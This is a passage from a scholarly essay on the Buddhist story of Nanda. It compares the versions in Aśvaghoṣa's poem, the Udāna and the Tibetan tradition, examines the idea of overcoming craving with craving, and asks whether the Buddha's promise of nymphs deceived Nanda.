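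Nanda sighs and looks down, and Ānanda reads the answer in his face. Ānanda says he feels both amusement and pity. He compares Nanda to someone who carries a heavy rock on his shoulder so as to have something to sit on. He says Nanda is celibate in order to have sex, just as a ram draws back in order to charge. He also compares him to someone who sees the honey but not the precipice.

Ānanda spends about thirty more verses explaining what is wrong with the prize. He says Nanda has already won and lost nymphs a hundred times over his countless past lives, and asks why he should want them again. Pleasures no more satisfy desire than brushwood satisfies a fire. If Nanda wants enjoyment, he can turn his mind inwards and find a better kind that requires no women, music or ornaments.

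Ānanda's main point is that life in heaven ends. King Śibi gave his own flesh to a hawk out of love for living creatures, and he still fell from heaven. So did Māndhātṛ, who had shared Indra's throne, and so have hundreds of Indras. When gods are about to fall, their clothes gather dust, their garlands wither and they begin to sweat. They drop to earth crying out for their groves, their ponds and their lovers. Ānanda says the pain of falling is greater than the pleasure that came before it.

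Near the end of his speech, Ānanda compares heaven to bail. A prisoner released through a guarantor enjoys the comforts of home until his time is up, and then has to go back. A man who reaches heaven through self-restraint will likewise come down again. The word for the guarantor is *pratibhū*, which the Buddha had used of himself in the previous canto. Cross's translation hides the repetition by using "I guarantee" in one place and "on bail" in the other. Ānanda is using the Buddha's own term to show Nanda how little the promise is worth, since the release it guarantees is temporary.

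Aśvaghoṣa does not indicate that the Buddha sent Ānanda. Ānanda comes once he knows that Nanda has turned away from his wife, exactly when the Buddha would have wanted him to, but he presents the visit as an act of friendship. The Buddha may have planned the disclosure, or he may have left Nanda with a false impression that Ānanda happened to correct.

### Nanda gives up the guarantee

Ānanda's words make Nanda deeply ashamed, as the other monks' words do in the Udāna. In Cross's *Canto 12*, however, Nanda is "indifferent to ridicule", and Aśvaghoṣa puts more weight on what Nanda has learned. Nanda was not a questioning man. He had assumed that heaven was permanent, and he is violently shocked to learn that it is not. He had forgotten his wife when he saw the nymphs, and he now gives them up because they are impermanent.

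Nanda goes to the Buddha in tears. "But for the nymphs I have no need", he says in verse 13, and he gives up the guarantee. He no longer wants to be reborn among humans or gods, and he asks the Buddha to explain his teaching both in outline and in detail. The Buddha is delighted. He compares Nanda's change of heart to the smoke that rises before a fire, and tells him that he has drunk poison and is about to take the antidote in time. Aśvaghoṣa adds that Nanda only seems to be free of passion and that his mind is not yet steady.

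The poem departs furthest from the Udāna here. The release is a formality in the Udāna, but in the poem Nanda chooses it for a reason he can state, while he still has his passions and before he has done any of the work that will free him. The nymphs therefore deserve less of the credit. They get Nanda over Sundarī and keep him in the monastery, but they do not lead him to awakening.

Nanda's decision is not quite as free as it looks, though. By the time Ānanda tells him the truth about heaven, he has already lost the desire that made him want to leave the monastery. He can now choose liberation over the nymphs, but the truth comes too late for him to choose between the monastery and his marriage.

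The Buddha urges Nanda to nurture his new wish for dharma rather than to stop wanting things, because people do nothing without first wishing to. He devotes the rest of the canto to *śraddhā*, which E. H. Johnston, an earlier translator of the poem, rendered as "faith". Cross objects that it means "confidence" and has nothing to do with religious belief. The Buddha's examples partly support Cross. A man digs for water when he needs it and is confident that it is there, and a farmer sows because he expects corn to grow. The Buddha also says that confidence becomes firm only when a person has seen or heard the truth. But Nanda has seen the nymphs himself and has only the Buddha's word for liberation, so for now he still has to trust his teacher.

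The next four cantos are mostly instruction. The Buddha teaches Nanda to be mindful and to guard his senses, which he compares to a village that never has enough. In Canto 16, the longest in the poem at ninety-eight verses, he explains the noble truths of suffering, its cause, its end and the eightfold path to that end.

In canto 17 Nanda goes alone to a glade beside a stream and sits cross-legged under a tree. A trace of desire soon returns out of habit. He drives it off, but another unhelpful thought follows, so giving up the nymphs had evidently not ended his passion. He examines his body and the world and finds nothing permanent in them and no self. In a long military allegory, he then fights his remaining faults until he becomes an awakened disciple. In canto 18 he returns to the Buddha to report his success and thank him, and he has no promise to release the Buddha from.

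### Bitter medicine for the reader

Aśvaghoṣa explains his method in the poem's last two verses, in *Canto 18*. He says he wrote it for the sake of liberation, but made it a poem to hold the attention of his audience, since most people love pleasure and resist liberation. He included material that does not concern liberation because poetry calls for it, and he compares this to mixing something sweet into bitter medicine. He asks his audience to take from the poem what leads to peace and leave the entertainment, as one extracts gold from dust.

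The translators differ over how much Aśvaghoṣa is confessing to. Cross has him "using a kāvya poem as a pretext" and then asking readers to be "aware of the deceit". Covill's translation, quoted in Pratilipi's *Poetry as Medicine in Ashvaghosha’s Handsome Nanda* (2008), has "in the guise of poetry" and then "Knowing this". Covill is closer on the second phrase, because the Sanskrit, *tad buddhvā*, means "having understood that" and doesn't mention deceit. Cross's addition has some basis, though, since *vyāja*, the word translated as "pretext" and "guise", can also mean a trick.

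Aśvaghoṣa treats his readers somewhat as the Buddha treats Nanda. He draws them in with lovers, gardens and nymphs, then has Ānanda explain why none of it is worth having. Unlike the Buddha in heaven, he also tells them what he is doing, though only in the last two verses, after they have taken in the teaching. But the poem is so full of sermons that his purpose probably surprised few readers, and any of them could have stopped reading.

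The essay in Pratilipi raises the possibility that Aśvaghoṣa wrote these verses to defend himself to fellow monks who disapproved of his sensual descriptions, rather than for pleasure-loving readers. This is a guess, and the same apology could have served both audiences. The essay's more serious objection is that sweetening the medicine encourages a love of sweetness. If Aśvaghoṣa may write sensual verse for a good purpose, readers may go on enjoying such verse and claim that they are reading it for the teaching.

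Ānanda has already described this problem in canto 11, where he compares Nanda to a man who wants to be ill because he enjoys the remedy. Ānanda talks him out of it. Aśvaghoṣa can't correct each of his readers in person, so he has to rely on an instruction at the end of the poem to discard its pleasant parts.

### The northern versions and the cauldron in hell

Another version of the story comes from the monastic code of the Mūlasarvāstivādins, a Buddhist school of northern India whose rules Tibetan monks still follow. The Sanskrit original of the discourse that contains it is lost, apart from a few quotations. The Chinese monk Yijing translated the discourse in the early eighth century, and a Tibetan translation of his Chinese followed in the ninth. Robert Kritzer translated that Tibetan text into English as *The Teaching to the Venerable Nanda on Dwelling in the Womb* (2025) for 84000,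 a project to translate the Tibetan canon. A second Tibetan version, inside the monastic code itself, comes directly from the Sanskrit. Shorter versions leave out Nanda's temptation and give only the lesson on pregnancy that follows it. The dates of the translations do not show whether the story in this form is older or younger than Aśvaghoṣa's poem.

In the poem, the Buddha works much harder to keep Nanda in the order. When Nanda sets off for home on his first evening as a monk, the Buddha conjures a chasm in the road. He then puts Nanda in charge of the monastery's upkeep. Nanda plans to slip away once he has finished sweeping, but the Buddha covers the clean ground with rubbish again, and every time Nanda shuts a door another one opens. Nanda gives up, takes a side road and hides beside a tree with drooping branches, but the Buddha makes the tree lift them. The Buddha then takes him to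 another city to get him away from his wife, who is called Sundarikā in this version. When that also fails, the Buddha thinks that he "must apply skillful means and pacify his mind". In this version, the Buddha himself uses the term "skillful means", and he has it in mind before the journey to heaven begins.

The one-eyed monkey appears again, and Nanda again defends his wife against the comparison. In heaven the Buddha sends him to look round on his own. He finds one palace with only goddesses in it, while everywhere else gods and goddesses are enjoying themselves together. When he asks the goddesses why, they say they are waiting for the Buddha's younger brother Nanda, who is practising properly as a monk and will be reborn there when he dies. Nanda hurries back, overjoyed. The Buddha tells him that he will have these pleasures if he continues to practise, but does not personally guarantee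 them, so Nanda has no guarantee to give up later.

Once they are back, the Buddha orders the other monks not to sit, walk or recite with Nanda, or hang their robes on the same peg as his. Nanda assumes that Ānanda, as a relative, will make an exception, and sits down next to him, but Ānanda gets up and leaves. When Nanda protests, Ānanda tells him that they are on different paths, because Nanda practises to be reborn in heaven and Ānanda practises to reach nirvāṇa, the end of craving and rebirth. Ānanda makes the same point in the poem, but there he speaks as a worried friend, while here he is carrying out a punishment the Buddha has ordered.

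Nanda is miserable, and the Buddha takes him to see hell, again sending him to look round alone. Nanda sees guards sawing people up, tearing out their tongues and boiling them in iron cauldrons. One cauldron is boiling with nobody in it, and he asks a guard why. The guard says it is for the Buddha's younger brother Nanda, who is practising to become a god and will come here after enjoying heaven for a while. Nanda is terrified that the guard will recognise him and throw him in alive, and he runs back to the Buddha in tears. The scene matches the one in heaven, where the attendants are also expecting Nanda and don't realise they are talking to him. The Buddha tells him that this is what is wrong with practising for a good rebirth, and that he should aim at nirvāṇa.

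Aśvaghoṣa only hints at the threat of hell. In one verse of canto 11, Ānanda mentions that a person who falls from heaven may end up among the animals, among the ghosts or in hell. In the northern version, hell has become a definite prospect for Nanda, with a cauldron already on the fire for him. The only fault the guard mentions is Nanda's wish to be a god.

The Buddha is more open with Nanda here than in the poem, since he explains in person why heaven is the wrong goal instead of leaving that to Ānanda. But he also puts Nanda under far more pressure. Aśvaghoṣa's Nanda changes his mind after hearing an argument he could have disputed, whereas this Nanda is too isolated and frightened to dispute anything. Fear alone does not end his infatuation, and the Buddha later lectures him at length on the thirty-eight weeks a child spends in the womb and the miseries of birth and life. 84000's summary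 describes this lecture as "the final method" for breaking the infatuation.

The Tibetan canon also contains a much gentler account of how Nanda became a monk. In 84000's *The Sūtra of Nanda’s Going Forth* (2023), a translation of a short discourse of unknown origin, the Buddha calls at Nanda's house and asks why he does not join the order. Nanda hesitates and offers to make donations as a layman. The Buddha replies that no donation compares with becoming a monk, and that a human birth is as unlikely as a blind turtle in a vast ocean putting its head through a floating yoke. This convinces Nanda to become a monk. The story has no bowl, monkey or nymphs, and it ends before the period in which he might miss his wife.

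## How is one craving supposed to undo another?

In Aśvaghoṣa's poem, the cure has five steps. The sight of the nymphs gives Nanda a stronger desire, which drives out his longing for Sundarī. The Buddha makes winning the nymphs depend on restraint, so Nanda's desire for them keeps him in training. Ānanda exposes what Nanda is training for, and Nanda is ashamed. Ānanda also shows him that he would eventually lose the nymphs. Nanda then turns his discipline towards a better goal, the end of craving. The Udāna contains all of these steps in outline except Ānanda's lesson about losing the nymphs.

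### What each step contributes

Nanda describes how the new desire displaces the old one. In *A Vision of Heaven*, Cross's version of canto 10, he tells the Buddha that when he used to look at his wife he had no interest in other women, and that now, looking at the nymphs, he has no interest in her. The same habit of mind that kept him faithful to Sundarī makes him forget her, which explains why the change is so quick. The method has a weakness, though, because a man who drops his wife for more beautiful women would presumably drop them for others more beautiful still.

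Nanda could satisfy his desire for Sundarī only by leaving the monastery, but the condition attached to the prize means he can satisfy his desire for the nymphs only by staying, and not until he dies. His lust therefore now keeps him there. Early in canto 11, which Cross translates as *Negation of Heaven*, Aśvaghoṣa remarks that the power of sense objects makes Nanda rein in his senses. This restraint gives his teachers time to work on him, but it would not by itself turn him against the nymphs. One verse of canto 10 describes ascetics who have made the same bargain. They earned heaven through austerities, and now the flirting nymphs enthral their weary minds. Johnston doubted that this verse was genuine, although both manuscripts have it. Without further intervention, Nanda would have become one of these ascetics.

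Exposing Nanda's motive works because the bargain is absurd. He had little reason to hide that he missed his wife, and in the Udāna he talks about the girl quite openly. But giving up sex in order to have sex looks foolish as soon as someone describes it. Ānanda also compares Nanda to a merchant who buys goods to sell at a profit and to a ploughman who scatters seed with a particular crop in mind. Both behave sensibly, so the fault lies in treating the holy life as an investment. However, people often go on wanting things they are ashamed to want, and shame might only have led Nanda to hide his motive better.

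Learning that life in heaven ends gives Nanda a reason to stop wanting the nymphs. Ānanda tells him that separation is the one constant there. This should affect Nanda strongly, since separation from Sundarī made him miserable in the first place, and he would suffer it again when he lost the nymphs. Ānanda's long list of those who fell from heaven includes King Nahuṣa, who ruled the gods and turned into a snake, and the god Viṣṇu, who fell screaming from among the nymphs when his merit ran out.

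Two of Ānanda's examples don't involve sensual pleasure. The sage Udraka attained a bodiless state but will still fall into the womb of an animal. Sunetra reached the world of the god Brahmā through seven years of loving-kindness, then came back to be born again. Johnston considered these two verses spurious as well. With or without them, Ānanda's argument covers more than nymphs, because he says that even all-powerful gods decay. Nanda therefore can't answer him by asking for a better heaven or more beautiful nymphs, since the same objection would apply. This step prevents one desire from giving way to a larger one indefinitely.

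Ānanda ends by telling Nanda to set his heart on release from the cycle of rebirth. Cross thinks Nanda first needed to shake off his low spirits and start directing his energy somewhere, and that the nymphs achieved this. But Aśvaghoṣa's Nanda comes back from heaven as sapless as a wilting lotus and only goes through the motions of practice. The bargain has kept him in the monastery and taught him some control of his senses, but in both tellings he starts to work hard only later, once he is ashamed.

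### Soda ash, lamps and doctors

Aśvaghoṣa defends the method in verses 42 to 47 of canto 10, while Nanda is staring at the nymphs and before the Buddha has said anything about them. He writes that a man washing clothes makes them dirtier for a while with soda ash to get the dirt out, and that the Buddha stirred up the dust of passion in Nanda in the same way. The image suits the word for passion, *rāga*, which comes from a root meaning "to colour" and can also mean a dye (Anālayo, 2009, *From Craving to Liberation*).

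The next verse describes a doctor who aggravates the faults in a patient's body to draw them out. Aśvaghoṣa then gives examples of stronger things overpowering weaker ones. The nymphs put out the beauty of human women as the rising sun puts out the light of a lamp. Great beauty blots out lesser beauty, a loud noise drowns a quiet one, and a severe pain kills a mild one. He concludes that "every great stimulus tends towards the extinction of a minor one". The word translated as "stimulus", *hetu*, ordinarily means "cause". In the last verse of the passage, the Buddha, who has no passion himself, wants "to fight passion with passion".

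Aśvaghoṣa uses forms of the same Sanskrit verb, *han*, "strike" or "kill", in most of these verses, but the verses describe two different processes. In one, the lamp, the quiet noise and the mild pain are still there, but something greater hides them. A lamp goes on burning in daylight, and people notice it again in the evening. If Nanda's longing for Sundarī were like that, it could return as soon as he stopped desiring the nymphs. Until then he would have the greater passion to deal with, so he would hardly be cured.

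The soda ash and the doctor are better comparisons, because there the new trouble goes away together with the old one. But they leave out that somebody has to rinse the cloth, since soda ash left in a dirty shirt only makes it dirtier. Likewise, the craving for the nymphs can't remove itself. In the poem, Ānanda begins to remove it by talking Nanda out of the bargain, and the Buddha's later instruction and Nanda's own meditation complete the process.

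Dhammapāla's defence is more careful, and Covill reports two versions of it. In his commentary on the Udāna, he compares the Buddha to a doctor whose patient has an excess of humours, the bodily substances that Indian medicine held responsible for disease. The doctor first makes the symptoms worse so as to purge them completely, just as the Buddha made Nanda's lust worse in order to purge it with "the medicine of the noble path". In his commentary on the Theragāthā, Dhammapāla compares the nymphs to the oil that a doctor has a patient drink before a purge. The oil only prepares the patient, and the path is the purgative. This second comparison fits the story well, and it gives the nymphs a smaller role than Aśvaghoṣa does when he speaks of one passion killing another. Dhammapāla also supplies the motive that is missing from the Udāna. He has the Buddha think, on the way to heaven, that he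 must make Nanda's lust subside by some skilful means.

Another Pali work, the *Questions of Milinda*, takes a different approach. In this dialogue, the monk Nāgasena answers a Greek king's difficulties with Buddhist teaching. According to Covill, the argument there is that the Buddha had many ways of liberating people, just as a doctor has many treatments, and that he chose to show Nanda the nymphs. This helps explain why the Buddha did not take every lustful monk to heaven, since most could presumably manage with the standard remedy of contemplating the body's unattractive parts. But it does not explain how looking at nymphs could help anyone, and the same argument would justify any treatment the doctor chose.

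However, in a discourse that Anālayo summarises, the Buddha uses a medical comparison to warn against indulging in sensual pleasures. He likens people who do so to a leper who scratches his sores and burns them over a fire, which brings momentary relief but makes his condition worse. Dhammapāla's patient also gets worse, and at that stage an observer could not tell from the symptoms which of the two was being treated, but the patient will then be given a purge.

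### Giving up craving by relying on craving

Buddhists seeking support for the method in the Buddha's discourses usually look to number 4.159 of the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, a large canonical collection arranged by number. In the translation *The Nun*, a nun sends Ānanda a message that she is gravely ill and asks him to visit. When she sees him coming, she lies down and covers her head. Nyanaponika and Bodhi (2007), in their anthology of the collection, report the commentary's explanation that she was in love with him.

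Ānanda sits down and tells the nun that the body comes into being through food, craving, conceit and sexual intercourse. People are to give up food by relying on food, which means eating only what they need to keep the body going and support the holy life. They are to give up craving by relying on craving. A monk hears that another monk has reached liberation and hopes to do the same, and later "he abandons craving, having relied on craving". Conceit works in a similar way, except that the monk hears the news and thinks, "Then why not me?" Ānanda offers no such procedure for sexual intercourse, and says only that the Buddha has declared "the cutting-off of the bridge". The nun gets up, bows and confesses that she has behaved foolishly.

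Not every translator has found a paradox here. In Woodward's older version, which the web page *Aṅguttara Nikāya* prints beside a newer one, the body "is dependent on craving" and craving "must be abandoned", but nobody relies on craving to abandon it. The readings differ because of where the full stop goes. The Pali text in dhamma.gift's *The Bhikkhunī* has it where Woodward's reading needs it. But in the same text, Ānanda's later explanation includes the single clause *taṇhaṁ nissāya taṇhaṁ pajahati*, "relying on craving, he abandons craving". So the paradox is in the discourse however the opening should be punctuated.

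Anālayo interprets the idea of using one craving to undo another as advice to proceed gradually, replacing unwholesome desires with wholesome ones until none are left. He points out that the *Nettipakaraṇa*, a Pali guide to interpreting the discourses, also allows for a wholesome kind of craving. He thinks this process requires wisdom, because a person has to tell the two kinds apart.

The craving that Ānanda recommends is a longing for awakening, which is very different from what Nanda felt in heaven. Nanda's craving for the nymphs was more of the same desire he already had, and at that moment he could not have told a wholesome desire from an unwholesome one. His craving was also sexual, and Ānanda excludes sexuality from what can be used this way. Nyanaponika and Bodhi write that food, craving and conceit can all serve the goal, but that "there is absolutely no skilful way" to use sexuality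 for it.

The Pali word in the exception, *methuna*, means intercourse, so a defender of the Buddha could reply that Nanda never touched a nymph and that the Buddha relied only on sexual desire, which is a form of craving. But in the commentary that dhamma.gift quotes, the demolition of the bridge includes the act's "condition", and Nyanaponika and Bodhi take it to mean uprooting sexual desire altogether. The setting doesn't help the defence much either. Ānanda is speaking to a nun who has fallen in love, and he does not offer her a more attractive partner, as the Buddha did with Nanda. According to the commentary, her passion had vanished by the time he finished speaking.

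Another discourse in Nyanaponika and Bodhi's anthology, number 6.39 of the same collection, counts even more strongly against the method. In it, the Buddha denies that greed can give rise to its opposite, adding that "it is rather greed that arises again from greed". Anālayo's distinction would allow one to exempt a longing for awakening because it isn't greed, but lust for five hundred nymphs is greed on any account. By this rule, Nanda's trip to heaven should only have made him more lustful, and that is roughly how Aśvaghoṣa describes him on his return.

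Discourse 4.159 does fit later parts of Nanda's story. Once he has renounced the nymphs in the poem, the Buddha encourages his new wish for the teaching, which is the kind of craving Ānanda describes to the nun. Ānanda's lesson to her about conceit also fits Nanda's story in the Udāna, which makes the discourse a better precedent for the mockery than for the nymphs. Nyanaponika and Bodhi explain that the monk's pride is hurt when another monk outdoes him, so he strives for awakening and overcomes pride in the process. Nanda's pride is hurt when his friends call him a hireling, and he too responds by training until he has no pride left.

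In *The Discourse to a Nun (on Craving)*, Tan (2005) subtitles the discourse "Fighting poison with poison" and calls it one of the earliest mentions of sublimation, the channelling of unacceptable impulses in acceptable ways. This fairly describes a monk who turns his envy into effort, but Nanda's impulse in heaven is as sexual as before, and only its object changes.

### The walk to the park

The brahmin Uṇṇābha, who questions Ānanda in another discourse, thinks it is impossible to use one desire to undo another. In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, he asks what the aim of the holy life is, and Ānanda replies that it is to abandon desire. When Uṇṇābha asks how, Ānanda lists four kinds of concentration, one of which arises from desire. In the translation *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15*, Uṇṇābha objects that the path would then be endless, because nobody can give up desire by means of desire.

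Ānanda asks Uṇṇābha whether he has ever wanted to walk to the park and found that the desire faded when he got there. Uṇṇābha agrees that he has. Ānanda argues that an awakened disciple likewise once wanted awakening and stopped wanting it on reaching it. This is a good answer to the charge of endlessness, because some desires are for getting somewhere and stop on arrival, and a series of desires can end if the last one is of that kind. The word they use is *chanda*, which covers enthusiasm and the intention to do something as well as desire in the bad sense. It is easier to believe that an intention ends when it is fulfilled than that a craving does.

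Wanting to go to the park ends on arrival, but desire for nymphs does not work that way. If it did, Nanda would have to win the nymphs to be free of it, and in the poem Ānanda tells him that he has already won them a hundred times in earlier lives. He still desires them. Sakka, who rules the nymphs' heaven, has everything the Buddha promised Nanda, and his craving has not ended either. Anālayo retells a discourse in which Sakka asks the Buddha how one becomes free through the destruction of craving. After hearing the answer, Sakka goes home and carries on amusing himself with his heavenly maidens at a pleasure pond. He comes to his senses only when the disciple Moggallāna uses supernatural power to shake his palace.

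Nanda's desire for the nymphs ended differently, since he gave them up without having had them. He is more like a man who turns back halfway to the park because he has heard it is about to close. Ānanda's answer to Uṇṇābha explains how Nanda could later stop wanting awakening, but not how he stopped wanting the nymphs.

### Why the nymphs do not simply take Sundarī's place

For a while the nymphs take his wife's place in Nanda's mind, and this leaves him worse off. He keeps his vows with his body but, as Ānanda puts it, "does not practise abstinence with his mind". His condition is also harder to detect than before the journey, when his tears revealed it. Ānanda learns the truth only by asking about a rumour.

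The second craving must therefore have been easier to remove than the first, or the Buddha would have gained nothing by the exchange. Aśvaghoṣa does not explain why. In cantos 8 and 9, a monk told Nanda that youth and beauty pass, and this made no difference to his love for Sundarī. But when Ānanda later told him that heaven passes, he gave up the nymphs. The most likely reason is that he wanted the nymphs in a different way. He loved Sundarī as a particular person with whom he had a life and to whom he had made a promise. He wanted the nymphs because they were the best available, and he had to earn them first. Learning that they wouldn't last therefore gave him good reason to give them up, while hearing that Sundarī would grow old gave him little reason to leave her.

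If this is right, the Buddha replaced an attachment that argument could not weaken with one that it could. This makes better sense of the story than the idea that a great passion destroys a small one. But the poem also allows the simpler explanation that Ānanda was a better teacher than the first monk. The first monk ranted at Nanda, who wasn't listening, whereas Ānanda spoke to him as a friend. Cross observes that the first monk had only a stick, while Ānanda also offered a carrot, the lasting enjoyment of a mind turned inwards. Nobody in the poem tries Ānanda's approach on Nanda before the trip to heaven, so we can't tell whether it would have worked without the nymphs.

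Ānanda's incentive raises the problem again, since he too offers Nanda something better than what he wants. Buddhist texts often do this. Anālayo cites a Dhammapada verse according to which it is reasonable to give up a smaller happiness for a greater one. He also cites a verse from the Udāna itself, according to which neither the sensual happiness of this world nor the divine happiness of heaven is worth a sixteenth part of the happiness of ending craving. Nanda made a similar comparison when he said that the Sakyan girl was not even a fraction of the nymphs, but in the verse the nymphs belong to the lesser happiness.

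The series of cravings is supposed to stop at deep concentration because the pleasure it brings is of a different kind. Anālayo explains that this intense happiness eclipses the pleasures of the senses, as the sun does the lamp in Aśvaghoṣa's verse. Unlike those pleasures, it doesn't stir up the underlying tendency to passion, so a person can prefer it to nymphs without acquiring a new craving of the same sort. A story about Nanda cannot establish this claim about what meditation is like.

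The canon suggests that people can get stuck even at this stage. It describes practitioners who come close to full liberation but reach only the stage below it. They are then reborn in a high heaven and become fully liberated there. The texts connect this with *dhammarāga*, "passion for the Dhamma". The commentary takes this to be a lustful longing for their own meditative experiences, which holds them back. Anālayo notes that one can also read the passages to mean that this passion carried them as far as they got.

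## Did the Buddha deceive Nanda?

The promise of nymphs kept Nanda in training only because he did not see that good practice would end his wish for them. If the Buddha had told him this in heaven, the offer would have lost most of its appeal. The Buddha probably did not lie to Nanda, but at least in Aśvaghoṣa's poem he let Nanda go on believing something false about the bargain.

### Lying, misleading and promising

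In *Tall tales, tathāgatas, and truth*, a study of Indian Buddhist views on lying, Nance (2011) describes a lie as a deliberate misrepresentation of what the speaker believes. An honest mistake is therefore not a lie, but a true statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false and means to mislead. Nance finds that the monastic rules against lying also concern deliberate misrepresentation. Buddhists hold that a buddha is never wrong about how things are, so anything false he said would be a lie.

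A person can also mislead others while saying only true things. In *Ethical Implications of Upāya-Kauśalya*, a paper on how ordinary people might use skilful means, Cheung (2015) counts withholding information as deception if it causes someone to hold a false belief, even temporarily. By this standard, a seller who keeps quiet about a house's damp deceives the buyer.

Promises are harder to judge, since a promise can be dishonest without describing anything. A borrower who promises to repay a loan but plans to disappear is dishonest, while one who expects the lender to let him off is not, provided he would pay if asked. Similarly, someone who guarantees a friend's debt usually expects never to pay, and nobody thinks worse of him for it. But the lender still gets his money from the friend, whereas Nanda would not get the nymphs from anybody if everything went as the Buddha hoped.

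### Could the Buddha have kept the promise?

Tan argues that the Buddha neither lied nor made a false promise. In the story, the nymphs exist, and Nanda could have had his reward if he had kept the rules for the rest of his life and never awakened.

This defence works only if the heaven is real. Tan also finds it easier to accept the journey as something like guided visualisation, in which the Buddha projected a vision into Nanda's mind. The two views are compatible, since a vision can show real things. But if the Buddha had merely made up the nymphs, he had nothing to guarantee.

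A more serious problem is that the Buddha could have delivered the nymphs only if Nanda had fallen short of the purpose of the holy life. Anālayo (2021), in *Skill in Means and Mindfulness*, points out that a pledge about Nanda's next rebirth means nothing once he is an awakened disciple. Such a disciple is also incapable of sexual intercourse.

In Aśvaghoṣa's poem, the Buddha guarantees that Nanda will be united with the nymphs if he keeps to his observance. Suppose the Buddha already expected Nanda to keep to it, awaken and never see the nymphs again. If the guarantee was a prediction, he believed it to be false, so it would be a lie by Nance's definition. If it was a promise, it could still be honest, just as you can honestly offer a friend a lift home while expecting him to walk. People generally understand that a promise lapses when the person it was made to no longer wants the thing.

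The Udāna supports the second interpretation. In *Ud 3:2 Nanda (Nanda Sutta)*, Nanda releases the Buddha from his promise, and the Buddha answers that he was "thereby released from that promise" when Nanda's mind was freed. Both treat the promise as having been binding until then, and a mere trick would not have required a release.

Tan compares the Buddha to a teacher who promises a gluttonous student his favourite dish once he has finished the meal in front of him. The student eats, finds that he is full and turns the dish down. The analogy fairly shows how a promise can lapse, but everyone knows that eating takes away the appetite. Nanda did not realise that his training would take away his desire for the nymphs. He also loses that desire permanently, while the student will be hungry again tomorrow.

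Tan also calls the episode a "transcendental prank". Joking would not excuse the Buddha if the promise were false. Nance quotes the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu, who rejects the claim, made in a popular verse, that untruths do no harm when told in jest, about women or at the time of a marriage. Nanda's case nearly fits all three exceptions.

How honest the promise was also depends on what the Buddha expected, which the Udāna doesn't settle. If he only wanted to keep his brother in the order, he may well have thought that Nanda would end up with the nymphs. If he foresaw everything, as Tan believes, he knew that Nanda would never receive them, which makes the promise less candid. In the Jātaka version, he is already thinking of making Nanda an awakened disciple before they set out, so he cannot have expected to deliver the nymphs.

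### What the Buddha left out

In the Udāna, the Buddha does not tell Nanda that life in heaven ends, that practice will remove his desire, or even that he must die before he can have the nymphs. Anālayo notes that this last point is only implicit in the Pali. The Tibetan version and two versions that survive in Chinese state it explicitly. An Indian listener would have known it anyway, so the Buddha was hardly concealing it.

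Much the same is true of the effect of the training. Nanda could have worked out, as his companions did at once, that a training meant to end craving was poor preparation for enjoying five hundred women. The Buddha hid nothing from Nanda here, but if he had planned the whole cure, he was counting on Nanda not to think about this, which is close to misleading him.

The case against the Buddha is stronger in the poem, because there Nanda holds a specific false belief that heaven is permanent. The Buddha had called the nymphs ageless, which is true in the sense that they do not grow old as humans do. But this was likely to strengthen Nanda's mistake, and the Buddha did not correct him. By Cheung's standard this is deception, even though Ānanda soon corrected Nanda.

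Both of the Chinese versions that Anālayo describes also include the visit to hell, so the Buddha corrects the false impression himself, as he does in the Tibetan version. Anālayo's comparison suggests that the scene sobers Nanda up, as the other monks' mockery does in the Pali version. This would have given storytellers a reason to add hell even if the omission hadn't troubled them.

### The Buddha's rule about speech

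In discourse 58 of the *Majjhima Nikāya*, the canonical collection of middle-length discourses, the Buddha explains what he will and will not say. In the translation on Access to Insight, an online library of Pali texts, the leader of the rival Jain order sends Prince Abhaya to trap the Buddha by asking whether he would ever say things that others find disagreeable. If the Buddha says yes, he is no better than ordinary people. If he says no, he must explain why he said that his cousin Devadatta was headed for hell, which greatly upset Devadatta.

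The Buddha replies that the question has no simple yes-or-no answer. He points to the baby on Abhaya's lap and asks what the prince would do if the child put a stick or a piece of gravel in its mouth. Abhaya says he would take it out, even if he drew blood, because he has sympathy for the child. The Buddha says that he speaks out of the same sympathy, and he lists six kinds of statement:

| True? | Beneficial? | Welcome? | What the Buddha does |
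|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Does not say it |
| Yes | No | No | Does not say it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Says it at the proper time |
| No | No | Yes | Does not say it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Does not say it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Says it at the proper time |

The list leaves out two of the eight possible rows, those for statements that are false but beneficial. The translator remarks that this possibility "is not even entertained". The word for "beneficial" can also mean "connected with the goal", and the Buddha may have thought that nothing false could lead anyone to liberation, or perhaps the question didn't come up. In either case, he does not give himself permission to tell helpful lies, so someone who admits that the guarantee was false can't use this discourse to defend it.

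If the guarantee was true, it belongs in the last row, because Nanda welcomed it and it helped bring him to awakening. The fact that heaven ends belongs in the third row, among truths that are beneficial but unwelcome, which the Buddha may hold back until the time is right. The time was arguably not right in heaven, since in the poem a lecture on impermanence had just failed. So the Buddha's silence satisfies the rule, at least if someone tells Nanda later. Ānanda does so in the poem, but nobody does in the Udāna.

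But the rule only covers individual statements. It leaves open whether the Buddha may create a false impression by saying something true, or make use of that impression while he waits for the proper moment. Abhaya had asked only about harsh words, and the example of the baby suits harsh words best. The prince hurts the child to remove something dangerous, but he does not trick it. The Buddha did nearly the opposite with Nanda by promising him something delightful.

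The later Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa, whom Nance quotes, explained the word for "false" in the rule against lying as "intentionally misleading". Taken broadly, this could cover a misleading truth, although he was discussing lies. He also judged how bad a lie was by how much of another person's welfare it destroyed. By that measure, even an outright lie to Nanda would have been a small fault, since it did him so much good. But Buddhaghosa claimed only that such a lie is less blameworthy.

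### The burning house

Helpful untruths get much more attention in the Mahāyāna, the later Buddhist movement that urged its followers to become buddhas themselves. The best-known example is in the *Lotus Sūtra*, which *Literal Means and Hidden Meanings* (Federman, 2009) dates to between the first century BCE and the first century CE. A rich man's house is on fire, and his children are too absorbed in their games to notice. He considers carrying them out or explaining the danger, but decides neither will work. Knowing what they like, he tells them a goat cart, a deer cart and an ox cart are waiting outside. They run out, and he gives each a magnificent carriage drawn by white oxen.

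The Buddha, who is telling the story, asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father lied, and Śāriputra says he did not. According to Reeves's *Appropriate Means as an Ethical Doctrine in the Lotus Suutra*, Śāriputra adds that the father would not have been a liar even if he had given the children very tiny carriages. Reeves thinks this is simply because the device worked and saved their lives. Federman draws a similar conclusion and, following another scholar, separates the father's intention from his motive. The father intended to say something untrue, but his motive was love.

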